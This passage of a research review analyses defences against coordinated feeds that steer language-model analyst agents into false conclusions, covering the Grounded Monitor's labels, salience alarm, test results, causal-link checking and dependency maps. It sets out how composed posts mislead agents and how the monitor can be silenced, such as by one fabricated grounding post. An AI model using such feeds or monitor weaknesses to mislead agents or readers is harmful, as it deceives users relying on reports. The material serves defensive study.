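A more principled way to judge a trajectory is to check whether its changes in belief are predictable. A rational reader cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it expected to become more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. The *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by regressing changes in belief on the beliefs that preceded them. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already favours, and a negative slope means it tends to overreact to new information. A related statistic compares how much a model's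 belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both measures to reasoning models choosing experiments, and found that the models overreacted to new data even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

These statistics need no record of the truth, which makes them attractive for breaking news. They could show that a particular analyst agent tends to overreact, which might help a developer choose a model. But because they are averages over many updates, they would not show which of this morning's feeds someone had arranged. The statistics also depend on whether the beliefs are decoded from inside the model or stated by it. In a study of strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that decoded beliefs followed Bayesian updating much more closely than stated ones in early rounds,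 but both got worse as play went on.

The synthetic worlds would allow a direct test of the January proposal. Researchers could show an agent the fragments one at a time and record its belief in the claim after each. Belief ought to rise sharply in a supported feed when one fragment completes the path between the two entities, but any large rise in an attack feed is a mistake because no fragment completes the path. A monitor could therefore infer little from the size of the jump without also checking whether the path was complete, which depends on what information the fragments contain about the claim.

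## Direct support: the Grounded Monitor

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues tested the Grounded Monitor, which examines what the posts in an agent's feed establish about a claim and ignores how the agent reacts to them. It runs before the agent gives its verdict. If the posts promote the claim but no single post would establish it, the monitor adds a warning before the agent's final question. It leaves the feed unchanged, so the agent loses no accurate posts. Because a separate model checks the posts, developers can also use the monitor with agents whose answer probabilities are hidden, which they can't do with response dispersion.

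### Labels and the alarm

GPT-4.1-mini compares each post with the claim and gives it one of four labels. Hu and colleagues illustrate the labels with the claim that several attackers coordinated the 2014 shooting in Ottawa.

| Label | When a post gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | If accurate, the post alone makes the claim true | Police confirm that several attackers coordinated the operation |
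| Abductive | The post promotes the claim, but establishing it takes a further fact | Gunfire at the War Memorial and at Parliament within minutes |
| Undermining | The post is evidence against the claim | Police conclude that a single gunman acted alone |
| Irrelevant | The post has no bearing on the claim | Residents should stay indoors |

Abduction is inference to an explanation. Several attackers would explain gunfire in two places, but so would one gunman who moved from one place to the other. The classifier is allowed to use earlier posts to work out who "he" is, but not as extra premises. A post that completes an argument begun in an earlier post therefore still counts as abductive.

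The monitor then withdraws the abductive assumptions and tests whether the claim still has support. It uses a type of engine that *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents for long conversations. That engine records which earlier statements each conclusion rests on, so that when someone retracts a statement, it can find every conclusion that depended on it. The idea goes back to the truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s. Because the Grounded Monitor handles one claim at a time and none of its assumptions depends on another, the procedure reduces to checking whether any post has the grounding label, and counting the posts with that label would give the same answer. The engine would make a difference only if the monitor also recorded how several posts support a claim together.

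The monitor also measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim. For a feed of n posts, of which g are grounding, a are abductive and u are undermining,

salience = (g + a − u) / ⌈n/2⌉,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of posts, rounded up. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The alarm fires if salience is at least 0.5 and g = 0. The group fixed the threshold of 0.5 before running its tests.

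### A seven-post feed

Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the example of a claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make the claim plausible, but a storm elsewhere or a computer failure could produce the same scenes at an open airport. An accurate official notice of the closure would prove the claim. Here is an invented feed with similar posts.

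| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| Flights to three cities are delayed | Abductive |
| Crowds fill the departures hall | Abductive |
| Passengers are sleeping on the terminal floor | Abductive |
| A taxi driver reports that police are turning cars away | Abductive |
| A flight from Oslo landed ten minutes ago | Undermining |
| The ring road has reopened after an accident | Irrelevant |
| A museum in the city centre has extended its hours | Irrelevant |

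Half of seven, rounded up, is four, so salience is (0 + 4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. There is no grounding post, and the alarm fires.

If the official notice replaces the museum post, salience rises to (1 + 4 − 1)/4 = 1, but the alarm does not go off, because a single post would then establish the closure. High salience alone therefore does not indicate a problem, since an honest feed about a real closure should promote the claim strongly.

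The threshold is low. In a feed of seven posts, the promoting posts need to outnumber the undermining ones by only two. In a feed of three, such as the one about the Kremlin announcement, one abductive post is enough if the other two are irrelevant.

The formula works less well when relevant posts arrive among many others, as they would in a timeline. If the original seven posts came with 33 unrelated ones, salience would fall to 3/20, or 0.15, and the alarm would not fire. A developer could fix this by leaving irrelevant posts out of the count. Five of the seven posts are relevant to the claim, so salience would then be 3/3, or 1, regardless of the number of unrelated posts. The group tested the monitor only on complete feeds, either composed or ordinary, so the effect of this change is unknown.

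### Composed feeds and ordinary posts

In the main detection test, Hu and colleagues ran the monitor on the feeds composed around the 158 deduplicated rumours and on the matching chronological feeds of randomly chosen posts. Both feeds in a pair had the same number of posts, and the monitor checked them against the same rumour.

The alarm fired on 144 of the 158 attack feeds (91.1%) and on 7 of the 158 chronological ones (4.4%). Salience alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.980. Of the 14 attack feeds the monitor missed, ten contained a post with the grounding label, so the other four must have had salience below 0.5.

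Precision in this test was 144/151, or 95%, but half of the feeds were attacks. Among 10,000 feeds of which 1 in 100 is an attack, the monitor would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and 439 of the 9,900 ordinary feeds, for a precision of 91/530, or about 17%. Because the test produced only seven false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%, which would put precision between roughly 9% and a third.

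A few of the seven alarms may not be mistakes. If ordinary posts happen to suggest a rumour without establishing it, an agent reading them needs the same warning. The monitor checks whether posts support a claim, so counting its alarms as right only when somebody composed the feed understates how well it does this.

Other features of the test make the monitor look better. The chronological feeds had an average salience of only 0.09, because most posts drawn at random from a large news event have nothing to do with any one rumour. An assistant asked whether Merabet was the first to die would retrieve posts about him, and honest posts about him would promote the claim far more than a random sample does. The false-alarm rate for such searches would therefore probably be higher than 4.4%.

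GPT-4.1-mini composed the attack feeds, judged how strongly they suggested the claim, and labelled the posts for the monitor. It found the feeds suggestive, as might be expected of the model that wrote them, and it might label another model's feeds differently.

### True claims composed the same way

A harder test is whether the monitor can distinguish rumours from true claims when the feeds for both are composed by the same procedure. Hu and colleagues composed feeds around 80 claims labelled true in the source data.

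| | Composed around rumours (158) | Composed around true claims (80) | Ordinary posts checked against rumours (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average salience | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.090 |
| Feeds with a grounding post | 10 (6.3%) | 31 (38.8%) | Not reported |
| Feeds that set off the alarm | 144 (91.1%) | 32 to 49 (40% to 61%) | 7 (4.4%) |

Salience performed at about chance here, with an AUROC of 0.502, so the whole difference has to come from the grounding labels. The number of grounding posts separated true claims from rumours with an AUROC of only 0.664.

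The paper does not report how often the alarm fired on the true claims, but its other figures put the rate between 40% and 61%, roughly ten times the rate on ordinary posts. No grounding post turned up in 49 of the 80 feeds, so the alarm fired on at most 49. Salience averaged 0.889, so the 80 feeds fell short of 1 by a total of about 8.9. Each feed below the threshold of 0.5 accounts for more than 0.5 of that total, so at most 17 feeds were below it. Even if all 17 were among the 49, the alarm still fired on at least 32 feeds.

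The label "true" isn't enough to tell whether these warnings were false alarms, because that depends on what the posts established. In some of the 49 feeds, the posts may have established the claim together. In others, the classifier may have missed a grounding post. Some feeds may not have contained enough evidence, in which case the warning was right by the group's November definition, even though the claim was true.

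The composing procedure may also have made grounding posts scarce. For rumours, it left out source items that stated the target. The true claims went through the same procedure with the same configuration, so it may have removed the clearest evidence for those as well. Honest posts about a real airport closure would often include the closure notice, so the monitor might raise fewer false alarms than it did here. A fair estimate of the false-alarm rate needs real, uncomposed feeds about true claims, which this experiment did not include.

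### The effect of the warning

Hu and colleagues next tested whether the alarm improves an agent's decisions. They used four open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1, each at 7B and 14B. Each model judged all 238 claims five times in each condition, for 1,190 decisions per condition. In the baseline condition, the model could answer only "true" or "false". In the monitored condition, it could also answer "uncertain", and it received a fixed warning whenever the alarm fired.

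An answer was correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour, so both "false" and "uncertain" were correct for a rumour. If a_R is the share of rumours that a model accepts and a_N is the share of true claims that it accepts, then

decision accuracy = [158(1 − a_R) + 80a_N] / 238.

Accuracy rose for all four models, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names of people and places. With fictional names and recomposed feeds, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points, to between 68.3% and 76.8%.

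The fictional names tested whether GPT-4.1-mini had labelled the posts partly from memory. When it saw the claims without a feed, it recognised the event behind 44.5% of those with real names and 5.5% of those with fictional ones. The grounding labels hardly changed. With fictional names, grounding posts appeared in 7.0% of the rumour feeds, compared with 6.3% with real names, and in 38.8% of the true feeds in both versions. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain the labels, which gives the monitor some support.

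The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Of the 238 claims, 158 are rumours, so an agent that never accepted anything would score 66.4%. The final scores with fictional names are only 1.9 to 10.4 points above that.

With real names, every model started below the score it would have earned by accepting nothing. Each model's final score was lower with real names than with fictional ones, so none reached 76.8%. Each had gained at least 11.2 points, so every baseline was below 65.6%. The model that gained 29.0 points must have started below 47.8%, so instructing it to accept nothing would have raised its score by more than 18 points without any monitor.

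To beat that simple policy, an agent must accept true claims at almost twice the rate it accepts rumours (158/80, or 1.975 times). The final scores with fictional names show that all four models met this condition, so they were separating true claims from rumours to some extent. It is unclear how they did so, because the paper reports only the combined score, not the two acceptance rates, and very different behaviour could produce the same score.

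| Final accuracy | If the agent accepted no rumours | If the agent accepted every true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 68.3% | It accepted 6% of true claims | It accepted 48% of rumours |
| 76.8% | It accepted 31% of true claims | It accepted 35% of rumours |

An agent in the middle column is very cautious and of little use to someone who wants to know what happened. An agent in the right-hand column is useful but still passes on a third or more of the rumours. A developer would need to know which kind of agent the monitor produces.

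The labels can also be scored without an agent. A program that accepted a claim only when the classifier found a grounding post would be right on 148 rumours and 31 true claims with real names, or 75.2%. With fictional names, it would score 74.8%, two points below the best model with the warning and 6.5 points above the worst, so at least one model would have done better by following the labels entirely. The program would still be a poor way to judge claims, since it would accept only 31 of the 80 true ones, and about a quarter of the claims it accepted would be rumours.

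### The warning and the "uncertain" option

Hu and colleagues introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They acknowledge this and describe the gain as a combined effect. The "uncertain" option could change answers even without a warning, since the model no longer has to choose between "true" and "false".

The warning also does more than report the monitor's finding. It states that somebody is steering the feed towards the claim, and it instructs the agent to treat the claim as unverified and to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" if the support is only abductive. An agent could raise its score by following this instruction without looking at the posts again. To measure the value of the monitor's judgement, the group would have to give the same warning on randomly chosen feeds, at the same overall rate, and compare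 the results. It would also need a condition with the "uncertain" option and no warning.

Earlier work gives some idea of what that last condition might show. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages. The models had to answer when the passages supported an answer and abstain when the evidence was missing or misleading. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well for missing evidence but not for misleading evidence.

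A composed feed resembles both missing evidence and misleading passages. The fact that would settle the claim is missing and no post contains a false answer, but the colluders have arranged the posts so that the evidence seems to be there. If agents respond to such a feed as they do to misleading passages, the "uncertain" option alone would achieve little, and the warning probably accounts for most of the gain. If they respond as they do to missing evidence, the option may account for much of the gain.

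Models are generally poor at recognising insufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking real-world claims, scored above 0.1 on the claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. The errors also seem to vary with model size. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier findings that large models tend to give a wrong answer when they should abstain, whereas small models abstain or make mistakes even when the evidence is sufficient. The four models in the monitor experiment are small by the standards of late 2026, so a warning that helps them may work differently on a larger one. Hu and colleagues included GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in their image study, but the Grounded Monitor was not among the defences they compared there.

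*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes a better way to score an agent that may withhold judgement. The researchers give a model the same question with increasing amounts of evidence. The model has to abstain while the evidence is insufficient, answer as soon as it becomes sufficient, and keep its answer when redundant evidence arrives. A model that always abstains or always answers fails the test. In the airport example, the test would present the seven posts with and without the official notice, and the agent would get credit only if it withheld acceptance without the notice and accepted the closure with it.

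Hu and colleagues propose evaluating the support labels and the final decisions separately, on both supported and unsupported narratives, to distinguish improved checking from a general reluctance to accept. Their results so far do not distinguish the two.

### Wrong labels and inaccurate posts

The monitor depends heavily on individual labels, because a single grounding label prevents an alarm whatever else the feed contains. The averages in the paper imply that the classifier gave 11 grounding labels across the ten rumour feeds that had any, so nine of those feeds had only one. Across the 31 feeds about true claims, it gave 39 grounding labels, and at least 23 of those feeds had only one.

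At least some of the 11 labels were probably wrong. If a post is accurate and would establish a claim by itself, the claim is true. So if a rumour is false, a grounding label means either the label is wrong or the post is inaccurate. If a rumour is unverified, the label could be correct, because the rumour may be true.

Hu and colleagues do not report how the classifier's labels compare with human ones. The experiments on the conversation engine suggest that accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of classifier. He and colleagues had four models sort the statements in a 13-turn conversation into eight types. With the same prompt, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. These scores are a reason to measure the monitor's accuracy but not an estimate of it, because the labels were different from the monitor's, the researchers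 wrote the conversation themselves, and GPT-4.1-mini was not among the models. The Liverpool group proposes that the classifier also return the words it based each label on, so that a separate verifier can test whether the label follows from them.

A correct label can also let a false claim through, because the label depends on what a post would establish *if it were accurate*. In the Ottawa example, a post in which the police confirm several coordinated attackers gets the grounding label, although there was only one gunman. A fabricated post like this would silence the alarm, and so would an early official statement that the police later withdrew. Undermining posts lower salience but never cancel a grounding label, so in the airport feed the alarm would stay silent even if the airport later posted that the notice was a forgery.

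The monitor therefore has to work alongside a fact-checker. The warning the agent reads describes each post as truthful. This was true by design in these experiments, but the monitor does not check it, so a deployed version should leave that assurance out.

A fact-checker could complement the monitor by checking the grounding posts first, since those posts can prevent an alarm. The 238 composed feeds with real names contained only 50 grounding posts. If one failed the check, the monitor could remove its label and apply the alarm rule again.

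### Choosing the claim, and the cost

In every test, the experimenters gave the monitor the claim to check. A deployed monitor would have to find the claim itself, because it can't label a post as grounding or abductive without a claim to compare it with.

A natural choice would be to check the central claim in the analyst agent's open report before the report reaches anyone else. This would also limit checking to claims that might do harm. But an analyst's wording may be vaguer than the attackers' target, or combine several claims in one sentence, and nobody has tested whether the labels stay accurate in these cases. A report may also be well supported in some parts and unsupported in others, so labeling the whole report "uncertain" would discard the sound parts too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions of this mixed kind, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on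 others.

Checking more claims produces more false alarms. If a developer checked ten claims against each ordinary feed, and each check had an independent 4.4% chance of a false alarm, 36% of ordinary feeds would trigger at least one false alarm. Claims about the same feed are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still be well above 4.4%.

The monitor makes one classifier call for each pair of post and claim. Checking seven posts against one claim takes seven calls, and checking forty posts against five claims takes 200. The calls can run in parallel because no label depends on another. One set of labels can serve all five analysts, and the symbolic step adds almost no computation.

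Reviewing the alarms could take more work than producing them. Hu and colleagues suggest that when an agent answers "uncertain," a person should check whether the posts jointly establish the claim or look for further evidence. At the rates from the detection test, with 1 attack in 100 feeds, 10,000 feeds would produce about 530 alarms. If each alarm took ten minutes, the review would take 88 hours and find 91 attacks. On difficult cases, a monitored system can also be no better than its reviewers. The group proposes measuring how often reviewers correct unsupported decisions or confirm sound ones, along with their time and workload.

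The agent could first search again, which would take less effort than human review. A grounding post may exist even if it is missing from the feed, and the agent can use the alarm to determine exactly what kind of post to look for. In the airport case, it should look for an announcement from the airport. If it found one, no person would need to review the claim.

### Single facts and interpretations

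The monitor recognises support for a claim only when a single post provides all of it. To find out how much this matters, Hu and colleagues divided the claims with real names into two types. Atomic claims state a single fact, such as a death toll or the identity of a suspect. Inferential claims interpret the evidence, such as the claim that a plane descended rapidly.

| Type of claim | True claims with a grounding post | Rumours with a grounding post |
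|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 29 of 72 (40.3%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Inferential | 2 of 8 (25.0%) | 2 of 38 (5.3%) |

Atomic claims made up 90.0% of the true claims and 75.9% of the rumours, so the group argues that a check for direct support is relevant to most of the claims people circulated during these events. The lower rate for true inferential claims fits the expectation that a single post is less likely to settle them, but with only eight claims the comparison is very weak.

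In the same figures, 43 of the 49 true claims without a grounding post were atomic, so inferential claims are not the monitor's main difficulty in this sample. The classifier usually found no post that would establish a true claim, even when the claim stated a single fact.

The form of a claim also doesn't determine how an agent reaches it. The claim about 13 hostages in the Sydney café is atomic, but the analyst that accepted it had inferred it from separate posts. The classifier could label all of those posts abductive, and the alarm could correctly fire. But the labels would be the same if another post had established that everyone counted was a hostage, because the monitor doesn't check whether the posts fit together.

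## Spurious causal links: checking how facts are joined

The analyst that reported 13 hostages in the Sydney café had read a correct count and correct reports of a siege. It went wrong in joining them. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues described errors of this kind with a causal graph, in which each point is an event and an arrow from one event to another means that the first caused the second. If V is the set of events and E_real is the set of causal links that hold in the world, the true account is

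G* = (V, E_real).

A misled agent instead believes

Ĝ = (V, E_real ∪ E_false),

where E_false contains at least one link and shares none with E_real. In other words, the agent has added a cause that does not exist.

E_real is unavailable while an event is unfolding, but a monitor can collect the links that the posts state and work out which further links follow from them. Let S⁺ be the combined set and B the links the agent relied on. The monitor then flags B \ S⁺, the links in B that are not in S⁺. This set includes true links that nobody has reported yet, but leaves out false links that a post states outright.

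### Links of time, number, identity and intention

Most of the links in the group's own examples are not causal. The table lists what an analyst would have to add to the posts to reach each of the six illustrated claims.

| Claim | What the posts leave open | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Merabet was the first victim | Whether anybody died before him | Order in time |
| The Germanwings flight left the radar at 9:39 | Whether that timestamp belongs to the loss of signal | Time |
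| There were 13 hostages | Whether everyone counted was a hostage, and whether the count missed anyone | Number |
| The Ottawa suspect was a convert | Whether the reported conversion took place | Identity |
| Ferguson police were running a smear campaign | Whether officers released material in order to damage Brown's reputation | Intention |
| Journalists had to stay in Moscow because of a Kremlin announcement | Whether an announcement was pending and was the reason | Reason |

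Only the last claim looks much like a direct link from cause to effect. A checker that searched reports for "because" and "led to" would miss most of the others.

Different kinds of link also need different tests. The claim that there were exactly 13 hostages rests on two premises. If everyone counted was a hostage, there were at least 13, and if the count also missed nobody, there were exactly 13. Public events alone rarely settle a claim about intention, so a checker should usually find such a claim unproven unless there is a document or an admission.

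Even causal links need care, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved her life. Order in time is transitive, and so is necessity, the form of causal link in the group's synthetic worlds. If A was necessary for B, and B for C, then A was necessary for C.

### Two posts that establish what neither one does

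Three events, A, B and C, can happen one after another in six orders. The statements "A before B" and "B before C" leave only ABC, so together they establish that A came before C, which neither does alone. The statements "A before C" and "B before C" leave two orders, ABC and BAC, so they don't establish whether A or B came first.

Suppose one post about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack reports that the gunmen killed people inside the building before coming out, and another that Merabet was still alive when they came out. Together the posts establish that people inside died before he did. If one post instead reports that the people inside died before the gunmen drove away, and the other that Merabet did, both could be true whoever died first.

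The Grounded Monitor, which looks for a single post that settles the claim, would probably flag both feeds, but flagging the first would be a mistake.

Hu and colleagues suggested provenance auditing as a defence in January, but it would need the same correction. The audit traces the path from the evidence to a conclusion and flags causal links "unsupported by any individual fragment". Taken literally, that rule would also flag the sound conclusion from the first pair of posts. An audit should flag a link only when no post or combination of posts establishes it.

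Once a program has the links, it can do this exactly for order in time, using the path test from the synthetic worlds. If there is no path from one event to the other, the program can produce an order of events that fits every post and contradicts the claim, such as BAC above. A reviewer could check that counterexample much faster than they could reread the whole feed.

### The steps of a link check

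In November, Hu and colleagues proposed extending their monitor to conclusions that rest on several posts, but they did not build or test the extension. It would identify the premises a conclusion needs, tie each one to its source post, and check the reasoning between them. Their example is the claim that a plane descended rapidly. A completed check of that claim, with invented readings, might look like this:

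| Premise | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The plane was at 38,000 feet at 9:31 | Second post | Stated |
| The plane was at 14,000 feet at 9:37 | Fifth post | Stated |
| Both readings are for the same plane | None | Added by the agent |
| It lost 24,000 feet in six minutes, or 4,000 feet a minute | The three rows above | Follows |
| That is fast for an airliner | General knowledge | Background |

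The check shows that the conclusion depends on both readings coming from the same plane. Including the same flight number in both posts would be enough to fix this weakness.

The last row is harder to handle because a check has to allow some background knowledge, or it would reject nearly everything. If it allowed all background knowledge, though, it might accept "the first person to confront gunmen is usually the first they kill". A developer could allow knowledge that holds regardless of what happened that morning, such as arithmetic and the meanings of words, but not assumptions about how the event probably went. That rule would need testing, since many assumptions fall between these two categories.

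Researchers have built methods for parts of this work. Hu and colleagues point to *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) and *Selection-Inference* (2023), which break a conclusion into premises and lay out the reasoning as explicit chains of evidence. He and colleagues describe ALCE and AutoAIS, which score whether the documents cited in an answer support it. They also describe VISTA, a 2026 system that reconstructs which steps in a conversation depend on which others, so that a person can analyse them afterwards. The provenance tracking that inspired the January proposal was designed to follow how information changes from one processing step to the next.

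Neither text paper reports a test of these methods on composed feeds. Citation checking alone would probably not be enough, since a summary can cite every fact correctly and still imply a false causal link by joining two facts with "so". The check needs to list each causal link as a separate claim, with a source or a note that it has none.

An audit also can't rely entirely on the reasons an analyst gives. Those reasons may establish the claim even if the model didn't use them to reach it. If they don't establish it, other posts in the feed still may, so the audit should search the feed for such posts before rejecting the claim.

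### A map of what each claim rests on

The group's most developed tool for this purpose is He and colleagues' conversation engine, on which the Grounded Monitor is based. A language model, the Interpreter, labels each statement, for example as an observation or a hypothesis. The engine stores each claim with a list of the records it rests on and a label for whether it still stands. It then applies a simple test to a claim c:

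c is grounded exactly when Dep*(c) ⊆ S.

Dep*(c) contains c and everything it depends on, directly or through other claims. S is the set of records still in good standing. The engine follows the recorded links backwards from c and stops if it reaches a withdrawn claim.

This test would pass the Merabet conclusion. Suppose the map holds two observations, that Merabet confronted the gunmen and that he died, and a hypothesis based on both, that he was the first to die. New hypotheses start in good standing, and nobody has withdrawn either observation, so all three records are in S and the engine returns "grounded". It has checked that the observations are still in good standing, but not that the hypothesis follows from them.

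Recording the missing link as a separate claim would solve this. The hypothesis would then also rest on the assumption that nobody died before Merabet. If the engine withdrew that assumption, the hypothesis and any later report built on it would lose their support. But a language model has to recognize that the assumption is needed, which the analysts in the experiments often failed to do.

The way the map handles support could also cause false alarms. When new evidence supports an existing claim, the engine adds it to the claim's list of support, and the claim passes the test only if every item on that list stands. For example, an official notice might establish that an airport has closed, and the engine might then add a taxi driver's report to the list. If the driver withdraws the report, the closure fails the test, even though the notice still establishes it. A developer could avoid this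 by recording each independent line of support as a separate argument.

### Results on revised facts

He and colleagues tested the engine on questions whose answers depend on facts that change. In ReviseQA, a model must judge a conclusion again after each of seven edits to its premises. In part of MemoryAgentBench, a model reads a long stream of numbered facts, 35% to 40% of which are later replaced, and answers questions about the current ones. The table compares ordinary retrieval of relevant text with evidence selected through the map, and gives the range over five models.

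| Task | Ordinary retrieval | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits all answered correctly | 36–51% | 51–63% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits answered correctly | 12–28% | 16–35% |
| Changing facts, one fact needed | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Changing facts, several linked facts needed | 4–13% | 64–74% |

In these runs, the benchmarks gave the engine the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from the raw text instead, accuracy on the two ReviseQA measures changed by at most just over two percentage points, so extraction works well on this kind of material.

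The last row is the closest to a link check because the model has to join several facts. But the numbered facts state their links openly, so the model only has to find them and discard the outdated ones. A montage feed is different because nothing in it is outdated and the link is absent.

A test by He and colleagues on long open-ended conversations suggests that this difference matters. When the evidence included a premise that somebody had later revised, the map raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249. When every premise was still valid, the map scored 0.347 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.353, with no significant difference for any of the five models. Every premise in a montage feed is still valid, so using the map only to remove outdated evidence would probably not help.

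The map is more promising after someone has found an error. In 64 scenarios built from case files, He and colleagues withdrew a premise and asked which later conclusions lost support. Checking only the conclusions that rested directly on the premise gave the exact answer in 13 scenarios, while following the links all the way gave it in all 64. If the police retract a statement, an operator could use such a map to find every report that needs a correction, including reports that never mentioned the statement.

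### How reliably models judge links

Language models are good at following links that somebody has already written down. On the same 64 scenarios, GPT-4o found exactly the right conclusions every time when it received only the relevant chain, which was about 550 tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) long. With the full 51,000-token outline, it was exactly right on 61 scenarios and included one extra conclusion in each of the other three. The five models did less well on the questions about changing facts, answering 74% to 85% correctly even when the map they received contained a complete chain to the answer.

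In the synthetic worlds, too, models accepted nearly all the claims that the stated links established, whether a claim needed one link or several. A link checker also has to reject claims when a link is missing, which those acceptance rates don't measure.

Research on causal illusions suggests that models find this second task harder. Psychologists often study such illusions by asking people to judge a contingency:

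ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

Suppose 80 of 100 people who take a remedy recover, and so do 16 of the 20 who don't. Both recovery rates are 80%, so ΔP is 0 and the figures are no evidence that the remedy works.

In January, Hu and colleagues cited *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro and colleagues, 2025), which applies contingency judgement to language models, and *ExpliCa* (Miliani and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates explicit causal reasoning. Hu and colleagues take this research to show that models mistake correlation for causation. A checker that did this would err in the colluders' favour. Both studies concern causes, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would notice that a count of people might not be a count of hostages.

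The checker could also put the false link into the map. If the Interpreter reads that Merabet was the first to confront the attackers but records that he was the first to die, the engine will treat the error as an observation. The engine's mathematical guarantees apply only to what the map contains, so they would not correct the mistake.

One precaution would be to show the checker a single post and a single proposed link, without the rest of the story. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, because context helps models interpret a statement. In He and colleagues' labelling test, Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score rose from 0.85 to 0.91 when it could also see a summary of the map. Even then, it got every label right on only 63% of turns. A checker might need enough context to work out who a pronoun refers to, but not so much that it fills in a missing link from the story.

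Small errors also accumulate over a chain. If a checker judged each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a four-step argument correctly only 81% of the time. A long chain that passes the check therefore deserves less confidence than a short one.

The synthetic worlds would be a good place to measure these errors. Researchers could have a model extract the links from each post, then compare them with the known links to count how many it missed and how many it invented. The path test could then show how often an invented link made an unsupported claim appear proven. This would separate errors in reading from errors in reasoning, which acceptance rates can't do.

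### When the decisive fact is missing

Even a perfect link checker could not recover a fact that the posts leave out. In the image study, Hu and colleagues describe a pair of photographs that omits the evacuation between the residents' wait and the rescue boat's departure. A checker could correctly report that the photographs do not establish that the rescuers abandoned anyone, but it could not report that the residents had been rescued.

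A better model would not remove this limit. If two different histories would produce exactly the same feed, any method that uses only the feed has to give the same answer for both or choose between them at random. It can withhold judgement, but it can't determine which history happened.

The example also shows a gap in the January definition, which gives the misled agent the same set of events V as the true account. The reader of the two photographs adds a false connection but is also missing an event, the evacuation, and removing the false connection would not restore it.

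A checker must also avoid treating missing information as evidence that something did not happen. For the image benchmark, Hu and colleagues recorded the verified events and relations in each video as a graph, and treated a missing link as unknown. A checker that treated a missing link as false could make the opposite mistake and report that no evacuation took place because no post showed one.

The remedy is to retrieve the source context, and a link check can help by identifying what to look for. In the Merabet case, the agent should look up who died before him rather than search for "Merabet first victim", which would favour posts that already promote the claim. With photographs, the agent may first have to find the original recording. The composed image feeds show publication times, and the attackers keep the capture times private, so the feeds do not show how much happened between two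 pictures.

The image study gives some reason to expect retrieval to help, because models accepted far fewer false claims when they saw frames from the whole video of ordinary footage. But this comparison was a control and did not test retrieval. The models were given frames from the right video, without the misleading feed alongside them. A deployed agent would have to find the recording, recognise the relevant part, and revise a story it might already have accepted. The study's main defences were votes, judges and detectors, which all worked from the feed without fetching the source.

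Retrieval would need support from the other methods in this section. In the experiments with changing facts, ordinary retrieval did badly partly because it returned old and current facts together. An agent that fetches more posts about an attack could also find an early report, its correction and later copies of the early report, and would need to track which replaced which.

For 38 of the 223 attack feeds in the November study, a reader had to infer from the source record that the claim was false. In these cases, an agent that found the right posts would still need to check the links between facts.

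Many of the other claims were refuted only by a later correction. An agent that searches within minutes of an attack may find nothing because the correction hasn't been published yet. It could mark the claim as unresolved, record the missing link, and search again before passing the report on. If the report has already gone out, the dependency map could show which later conclusions need correcting.

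The existing datasets would allow a fair test of retrieval. Researchers could give an agent a composed feed and a tool for searching the rest of the event's posts or video frames, then record whether it finds the decisive item and whether it changes its verdict. Some feeds should concern true claims. Researchers should also withhold the decisive item in some runs to see whether the agent reports that it could not find an answer or fills the gap itself.

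## Agreement and corroboration: majority votes and judge agents

On the *Charlie Hebdo* feed, five analysts and a judge all concluded that Ahmed Merabet was the first to die. All six verdicts were based on the same seven posts, and a second report corroborates a first only if it uses evidence that the first did not. A user would probably still trust six matching verdicts more than one.

Write F for the feed, h for the claim and R₁ to R₅ for the reports. If the analysts know nothing about the event beyond the feed, they would write the same reports whether or not h is true. For a judge that has read the feed, therefore,

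P(h | F, R₁, …, R₅) = P(h | F).

The reports can still help as arguments, because an analyst may notice something the judge missed. Their number should count for nothing.

A judge that does count agreeing reports can go badly wrong. Suppose it initially gives the Merabet claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1/4, and treats each report as independent testimony that triples the odds (the numbers are invented). Five reports raise the odds to 3⁵/4, or about 61, which is a probability of 98%. If the judge treated the five as one source, the probability would be 43%. People make a similar mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Weaver and colleagues in which one person repeating an opinion created an impression of wider agreement.

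### When a vote helps

Majority voting reduces errors under two premises: each voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters do not share their errors. If each of five voters is wrong with probability w, independently of the others, the chance of a false majority is

10w³(1 − w)² + 5w⁴(1 − w) + w⁵.

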